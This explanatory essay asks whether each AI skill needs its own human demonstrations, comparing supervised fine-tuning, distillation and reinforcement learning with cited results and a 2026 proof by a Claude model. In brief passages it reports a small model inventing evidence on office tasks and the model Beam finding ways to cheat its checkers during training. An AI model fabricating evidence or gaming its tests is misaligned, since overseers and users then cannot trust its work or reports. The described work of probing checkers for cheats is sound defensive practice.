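Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal (2025), in *RL's Razor*, found that a model forgets more the further training moves it from its starting point on the new task, as measured by the KL divergence. Reinforcement learning tends to move it less than SFT does. If a model solves a problem a quarter of the time, filtering out its wrong answers gives a divergence of $\log 4$, or 1.4. If SFT instead made the model always reproduce one 1,000-token demonstration, and the model had originally given those tokens an average probability of 0.8, the divergence would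 be about $1000\times\log(1/0.8)$, or 223. Real fine-tuning moves the model much less than that, but still toward reproducing the demonstrations.

Imitation also trains the student to continue text that the teacher wrote, while in use the student has to continue its own. If the student has a 1% chance in each sentence of doing something the teacher would never do, it has a 63% chance of doing so at least once in 100 sentences, and the demonstrations may never have shown it how to recover.

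Distillation is also limited by the teacher's ability. A student that matched its teacher perfectly would make the same mistakes. Discarding the teacher's wrong solutions helps a little, but the student still learns only from problems the teacher can solve. A reward doesn't have this limit, because a correct answer can earn it even if no teacher has ever produced that answer. DeepSeek expected further reinforcement learning to substantially improve its distilled models, and concluded that going beyond human ability may still need stronger base models and more reinforcement learning.

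### Letting the student write

On-policy distillation addresses the mismatch by having the student write the solutions and the teacher score every token. A common score for a token $y_t$ is

$$\log\frac{\pi_{\text{teacher}}(y_t\mid x,y_{<t})}{\pi_{\text{student}}(y_t\mid x,y_{<t})}.$$

If the student gave its token a probability of 0.6, the score is −4.1 when the teacher would have given it 0.01 and +0.15 when the teacher would have given it 0.7. The student therefore gets detailed feedback on its own mistakes, even if every attempt ends in a wrong answer.

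The *Qwen3 Technical Report* (2025) compares on-policy distillation with reinforcement learning, starting both from the same 8-billion-parameter model, which had already gone through ordinary distillation. Reinforcement learning raised the model's AIME 2024 score from 55.0% to 67.6% in 17,920 GPU hours, while on-policy distillation raised it to 74.4% in 1,800. Pass@64 stayed at 90.0% with reinforcement learning and rose to 93.3% with distillation, a difference of one problem. As in DeepSeek's comparison, the teacher already existed, and the GPU hours don't include its training.

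This method still depends on starting probabilities, but those of single tokens rather than whole solutions. Suppose the student gives the decisive next token a probability of one in a million and the teacher gives it 0.9. The student will almost never write that token, so the teacher will almost never score it. Even averaged over every token the student might write, the update toward this token is scaled by one in a million. In ordinary distillation on the teacher's full probabilities, the update is proportional to the difference, $0.9-0.000001$. It therefore makes sense to start with the teacher's text, as Qwen's developers did, and switch to the student's once the student sometimes writes the right tokens.

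Self-distillation doesn't need a separate teacher model. In SDPO, the teacher was a copy of the model with an error message in its prompt. Shenfeld, Damani and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Distillation Enables Continual Learning*, replaced the error message with a demonstration. The student writes its own answer without seeing the demonstration and learns from the probabilities that the teacher gives to each token. Because the teacher still writes much as the student does, the targets stay close to what the model already produces, and the model forgets less than with SFT. The method is limited by the model's ability to follow the demonstration. If a worked solution in the prompt doesn't change what the model would write next, the teacher's probabilities match the student's and the student learns nothing.

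## Whether every skill needs its own demonstrations

The argument for demonstrating every skill starts from three claims. There are many useful skills, models initially have almost no chance of succeeding at many of them, and reinforcement learning can't get started when success is that unlikely. If all three are true, it seems to follow that people must demonstrate each missing skill.

The conclusion that every skill needs its own demonstrations follows only if training on one skill does little for others, only a demonstration can produce a first success, and only people can teach. Models have had first successes through easier problems, partial credit or more attempts, and developers often use another model as the teacher. The argument therefore depends mostly on whether practice at some skills raises a model's initial chance of success at others. If it does, far fewer skills will need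 separate teaching.

### Counting skills

The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel (2025), in *Thoughts on AI progress (Dec 2025)*, describes a supply chain of companies that build training environments for particular skills, such as using a web browser or building a financial model in Excel. He takes this as a sign that models generalize poorly, since people don't have to rehearse every piece of software they might use. He thinks the extra training is pointless if models will soon learn on the job, and that human-level AI isn't close if they won't.

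One of Patel's examples comes from a biologist who has to decide whether a dot on a slide is a macrophage, a kind of immune cell, or only looks like one. An AI researcher replied that it would be easy to train a model to do this. Patel answers that a custom training run for one laboratory's way of preparing slides isn't worth the effort, and that the laboratory would need another run for its next small task.

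Even a guesser gets about half of all yes-or-no questions right, so reinforcement learning would start with plenty of successes to learn from. The obstacle is the expense of collecting labelled slides and running the training for a task that only one laboratory has. Demonstrations wouldn't avoid that expense, because in a task like this the correct label is both the demonstration and the answer used to grade the model.

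Patel considers the reply that it's more efficient to teach a skill once, during training, than to have the model relearn it for every user. Patel accepts this for common tools such as browsers and terminals, but argues that most jobs depend on skills specific to one company. Patel adds that if developers really expected to automate AI research soon, they wouldn't need to teach their models to make consultants' slides.

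Developers' spending is weaker evidence than this suggests. Suppose a model that has never practised with spreadsheets builds a correct financial model 60% of the time from what it learned elsewhere, and a month of spreadsheet training would raise that to 90%. A company with paying customers would buy the training even though most of the skill had transferred. Also, an environment is a place to practise, and it contains no demonstrations unless somebody adds them.

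### Training in one domain and testing in another

Cheng, Hao and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting Reinforcement Learning for LLM Reasoning from A Cross-Domain Perspective*, measured transfer with Guru, a collection of 92,000 checkable problems in six domains: mathematics, programming, science, logic puzzles, simulation (such as predicting a program's output without running it) and questions about tables. They trained Qwen2.5 base models with 7 and 32 billion parameters on 3,000 problems from one domain at a time, then tested them on all six.

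Training on problems from other domains raised scores in mathematics, programming and science, while scores in logic, simulation and tables rose mainly when training included that domain. The researchers suspect that pretraining had covered mathematics, programming and science so thoroughly that almost any reasoning practice could bring out those abilities. They didn't vary the pretraining data, so this remains a hypothesis. Training on other domains also helped much less on AIME 2024 than on easier mathematics tests.

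The domains that needed their own training could be trained without demonstrations. Reinforcement learning started directly from the base models and rewarded only correct answers. A model trained on a mixture of all six domains generally matched or beat the models trained on a single domain.

The gap was widest on zebra puzzles, in which the solver uses a list of clues to work out who lives in which house. A 7-billion-parameter model trained on the full Guru collection scored 39.4%, while three models of the same size trained mainly on mathematics or science scored 1% or less. But the test gives partial credit, so even random guesses should score well above 1%. The other three models probably failed to give answers in the required form, and some of what the Guru model learned may have been how to format an answer.

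Guru also provides little evidence about skills with the lowest chance of success before training. The researchers discarded every problem that a stronger model failed in all 16 attempts, because such problems are often ambiguous or have wrong answer keys.

Training in one domain can also hurt performance in another. When Cheng, Hao and colleagues trained a model on harder mathematics problems instead of an unfiltered set, it scored higher on AIME 2024 (21.7% compared with 15.8%) but lower on HumanEval, a fairly easy programming test (73.1% compared with 82.3%).

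Huan, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Does Math Reasoning Improve General LLM Capabilities?*, compared how well practice and demonstrations transfer. They trained three copies of Qwen3-14B-Base on mathematics alone. Two copies learned from a larger Qwen model's correct solutions, one with long reasoning and the other with short. The third was trained with GRPO and was given only the final answers. Each figure below averages four tests.

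| Training | Mathematics | Other reasoning | Other tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (base model) | 27.7% | 30.2% | 45.7% |
| SFT on long solutions | 49.8% | 45.3% | 21.1% |
| SFT on short solutions | 32.3% | 44.1% | 29.0% |
| Reinforcement learning | 53.8% | 51.0% | 53.2% |

One planning test accounts for most of the gains in other reasoning. The base model scored 10.7% on it, and all three trained copies scored between 65% and 70%. On the other three tests, which cover science, programming and medicine, the base model averaged 36.6%, the copy trained on long solutions 37.5%, and the copy trained with reinforcement learning 46.2%.

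The last column, which covers tasks such as following instructions and answering questions in a conversation, probably exaggerates how much the SFT copies forgot. On HaluEval, a test of recognizing made-up statements, the score of the copy trained on long solutions fell from 35.7% to 2.3%. Guessing yes or no would score far higher, so the copy was probably not answering in the required format.

In a wider comparison of more than 20 released models, skills also transferred better after reinforcement learning than after SFT. Demonstrations in mathematics may therefore do little to reduce the need to teach other skills, while reinforcement learning in mathematics may reduce it more. However, the base model could already answer some questions on every test, so these results are about improving weak skills rather than teaching missing ones.

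Beam provides a check at much larger scale. For about a quarter of its reinforcement learning, it practised only mathematics, science and competitive programming, and its software-engineering scores held steady. For another eighth of the run, it practised only software engineering, and its science and programming scores didn't fall. These results suggest that Beam didn't forget the skills it wasn't practising, but they don't show transfer between skills. The rise in its web-search score before it had practised any searching is better evidence of transfer.

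### Where demonstrations enter current training

Developers who publish their methods still use demonstrations in 2026, mostly to prepare a model for a broad field of work. Other models write many of these demonstrations. For *DeepSeek-V4* (2026), the developers trained a specialist model in each domain with SFT and GRPO, in that order, then distilled more than ten specialists into one model. *Nemotron 3 Ultra* (2026) describes a general SFT stage, followed by RLVR and distillation from specialized teachers. The SFT data for *Muse Glimmer 30B* (2026) included both synthetic and human examples.

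Some skills are now taught before reinforcement learning begins. *K2-Horizon* (2026) started reinforcement learning for five specialists, in areas such as search and scientific reasoning, after mid-training had already introduced tool use. Beam's mid-training drew on textbooks, changes to public software and online questions with accepted answers, which models rewrote as worked tasks and tutorials. In one case, a model answered each rewritten question without seeing the accepted answer, and the developers kept valid answers that took a different approach. People had already written the source material for other purposes, so the developers didn't have to commission an expert for each skill.

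Reinforcement learning can also produce the demonstrations. Verma points out that R1's second round of SFT used the best outputs from the model that had just finished reinforcement learning. Verma describes R1 and Qwen3 as following the same pattern, in which imitation establishes the form of a response and reinforcement improves the model's judgement.

*DRTriton* (2026) deals with writing programs in Triton, a language for graphics processors. A base model may almost entirely lack this skill. Most of the base model's programs wouldn't compile, so reinforcement learning would have had very few successes to learn from. The developers asked DeepSeek-R1 or GPT-5.2 for examples and kept 2,026 that passed their checks. Each example contained one main operation, and together they covered 61 operations, with about 33 examples for each. There are 3,721 ways to put two of those operations in order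 and 226,981 ways to order three, so demonstrating every combination would have been impractical. The developers left the harder programs to reinforcement learning.

Demonstrations can also teach a way of working. In *Agent-R²* (2026), a 4-billion-parameter model learned office tasks from about 4,000 synthetic examples. Before training, it couldn't find the spreadsheet values it needed for a report on materials tests and invented evidence instead. SFT made it explore its files for longer, and reinforcement learning made it finish tasks more reliably. The rate of shortcuts fell to 16% after SFT and to 11% after reinforcement learning.

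### What developers buy

Patel quotes the AI researcher Beren Millidge, who attributes much of the progress on benchmarks to "billions of dollars spent paying PhDs, MDs, and other experts" to write questions, example answers and reasoning. A question with a checkable answer is enough for RLVR, while the written-out reasoning is a demonstration. In the quotation, Millidge doesn't say how much of the money went to each.

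Beam's developers collected several million checkable tasks from open sources, vendors and their own software, and discarded most of them. The vendors' tasks were good and difficult but expensive, and the developers found they needed their own task generators to reach the scale they wanted.

Some of these tasks came with a solution that the model wasn't meant to see. For example, a task in which the model operates a computer through text commands included instructions, a working environment, a checker and a reference solution. The engineers ran the reference solution five times to confirm that the checker always accepted it, and ran a script that did nothing five times to confirm that the checker always rejected it. So a developer may pay an expert for a solution to test the checker, without training a model to imitate it.

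### Writing a checker instead of a solution

A checker saves the most work when it covers many problems. If an expert needs two hours to write a worked solution and a skill takes 1,000 solutions, the demonstrations take 2,000 hours. A programmer might spend 100 hours writing software that generates zebra puzzles and checks the answers, and the software could then supply as many puzzles as training could use.

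Software engineering is less convenient because each task needs its own tests. For Beam, AI agents wrote many of these tests and confirmed that the tests failed before the correct change to the program and passed after it. Other agents looked for tests that rejected valid solutions or accepted incomplete ones. For command-line tasks, an agent also tried to earn full marks with a wrong solution, and the developers discarded every task where it succeeded. Beam still found new ways to cheat during training, so the developers had to keep updating the instructions for the model that looked for cheating.

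Even a short numerical answer can be hard to grade. If the answer key gives 3.5 m/s, a grader may or may not accept 3.51 m/s or 351 cm/s. Beam's developers found their graders inconsistent on such answers, so they rewrote questions to specify the units and precision. They also removed questions with easily guessed answers, because these could teach a model to guess.

Models did much of this work, so the human effort per task can be small even when the whole project is large. In *Autodata* (2026), a model writes both the training questions and the rubrics for grading them. Reinforcement learning on about 1,300 of these examples raised Qwen3.5-4B's average score on one test from 0.630 to 0.774. Training on questions from a simpler method raised it to 0.727. Models also wrote the test's rubrics, so an expert might see a smaller improvement.

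DeepSeek used a similar approach for tasks without a simple right answer. In *DeepSeek-V4*, the model being trained also grades responses against rubrics, and its reinforcement learning includes practice at grading. DeepSeek says this needs only a small, varied set of human judgements. However, the model's blind spots could then affect its grades as well as its answers, a risk that doesn't arise when a program grades answers by running tests.

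### Experience in place of human data

Silver and Sutton (2025), in *Welcome to the Era of Experience*, argue that models should learn mostly from the results of their own actions. They say imitation can make a model competent, but human data doesn't contain new theorems or technologies to imitate. Human graders who judge plans before anyone has tried them also limit a model, because they can't reward a strategy whose value they don't recognize. Silver and Sutton would rather reward measured results, such as a student's exam marks or the strength of a new material. Like partial credit, such measurements can rank attempts that all fall short of the target, though there is nothing comparable to measure for a mathematical conjecture.

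Silver and Sutton's main example from mathematics is AlphaProof, which achieved a medal-level score at the International Mathematical Olympiad. It started with about 100,000 formal proofs written by people, then generated 100 million more through reinforcement learning, or about a thousand for each human proof. This is good evidence that a model doesn't need a demonstration for every theorem, though AlphaProof did start with some. Silver and Sutton expect a small amount of human data to support a large amount of independent learning.

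According to Physics World, Silver said at a forum in Heidelberg that giving AI the knowledge people already have doesn't answer the deepest question, which is how it can learn to solve problems for itself. Answering it is a scientific goal, but a developer who wants a useful product may be content to supply the knowledge.

Sutton and a former student, Khurram Javed, have since founded a company to build agents that never stop learning. In Sequoia Capital's podcast interview *Rich Sutton and Khurram Javed*, they call synthetic data "a big mistake" because the world is too complex for any simulator to capture. Their conclusion resembles Patel's, since an agent that keeps meeting new situations can't rely on skills it acquired in advance, however many demonstrations or training environments it learned from.

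A more sceptical view is that language models still get most of their abilities from imitating people, and that reinforcement learning makes a comparatively small, though valuable, change. This view is based partly on how much information pretraining and rewards each provide, and partly on the fact that models still reason in mostly readable language, even though rewarding the final answer doesn't directly encourage them to. On this view, models do best where they have both human examples and checkable results, as in debugging software. AlphaZero went far beyond human knowledge of chess with rewards alone, but that doesn't show that a language model could do the same in a field people have never thought about.

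A model might keep using English because it works well, so readable reasoning is only indirect evidence. But even if the sceptics are right, their argument supports broad pretraining on human knowledge and doesn't imply that someone must demonstrate each skill separately, since one textbook can supply ideas for many tasks its author never considered.

### Proofs that nobody had demonstrated

On 2 December 2026, Anthropic released a proof by an internal Claude model that settles the invariant subspace problem. The problem concerns linear operators, which turn vectors into other vectors. An invariant subspace is a part of the space that an operator never moves vectors out of. For example, rotating three-dimensional space about a vertical axis keeps every horizontal vector horizontal, so the horizontal plane is invariant.

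For decades, mathematicians had asked whether every bounded operator on an infinite-dimensional, separable complex Hilbert space (a kind of space with lengths and angles) has a closed invariant subspace other than zero and the whole space. The Claude model proved that the answer is no by constructing an operator without one. *GCY's audit of the claimed counterexample to the invariant subspace problem* (Go Check Yourself, 2026) describes a fresh rebuild of the formal proof. Three independent proof checkers accepted it, and the auditors confirmed that the formal statement matches the original problem.

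Chip.pl's *Claude rzuca wyzwanie matematyce* (2026) describes a construction with familiar ingredients. It joins larger and larger finite-dimensional spaces using nilpotent operators, which turn every vector into zero after enough applications. For example, one such operator shifts (a, b, c) to (0, a, b), then (0, 0, a), then (0, 0, 0). Small adjustments at each stage make it possible to reach a limiting operator on an infinite-dimensional space. Mathematicians had already found counterexamples in some Banach spaces, which have lengths but not necessarily angles.

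Nobody had proved this result before the model did, so a model can produce an important result without being shown a worked solution to that problem. But the model could have learned about nilpotent operators, limits and the earlier counterexamples from human mathematics, so the proof is not an example of learning a field from rewards alone.

The discovery is also weak evidence of how much reinforcement learning raised the model's chance of success. An open problem needs only one correct proof, and a formal checker can pick it out from any number of failures, so even a very low pass rate may have been enough. The pass rate before reinforcement learning might have been similar or far lower. As with other closed models, outside researchers can't check this without access to the earlier version.

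The public accounts credit the proof to an internal research model and explain how people and software checked its work, but they don't explain how Anthropic trained it. Other developers' methods differ too much for us to infer Anthropic's from them. AlphaProof trained on formal proofs, whereas Beam's developers removed questions that asked for proofs and rewrote others to have short answers. For instance, they changed a request to derive the moment of inertia of a disk into a question about its value. If the Claude model had trained only on short answers, its proof would be striking evidence of transfer. If it had trained on millions of formal proofs, the result would be more like AlphaProof's, but for a much harder theorem.
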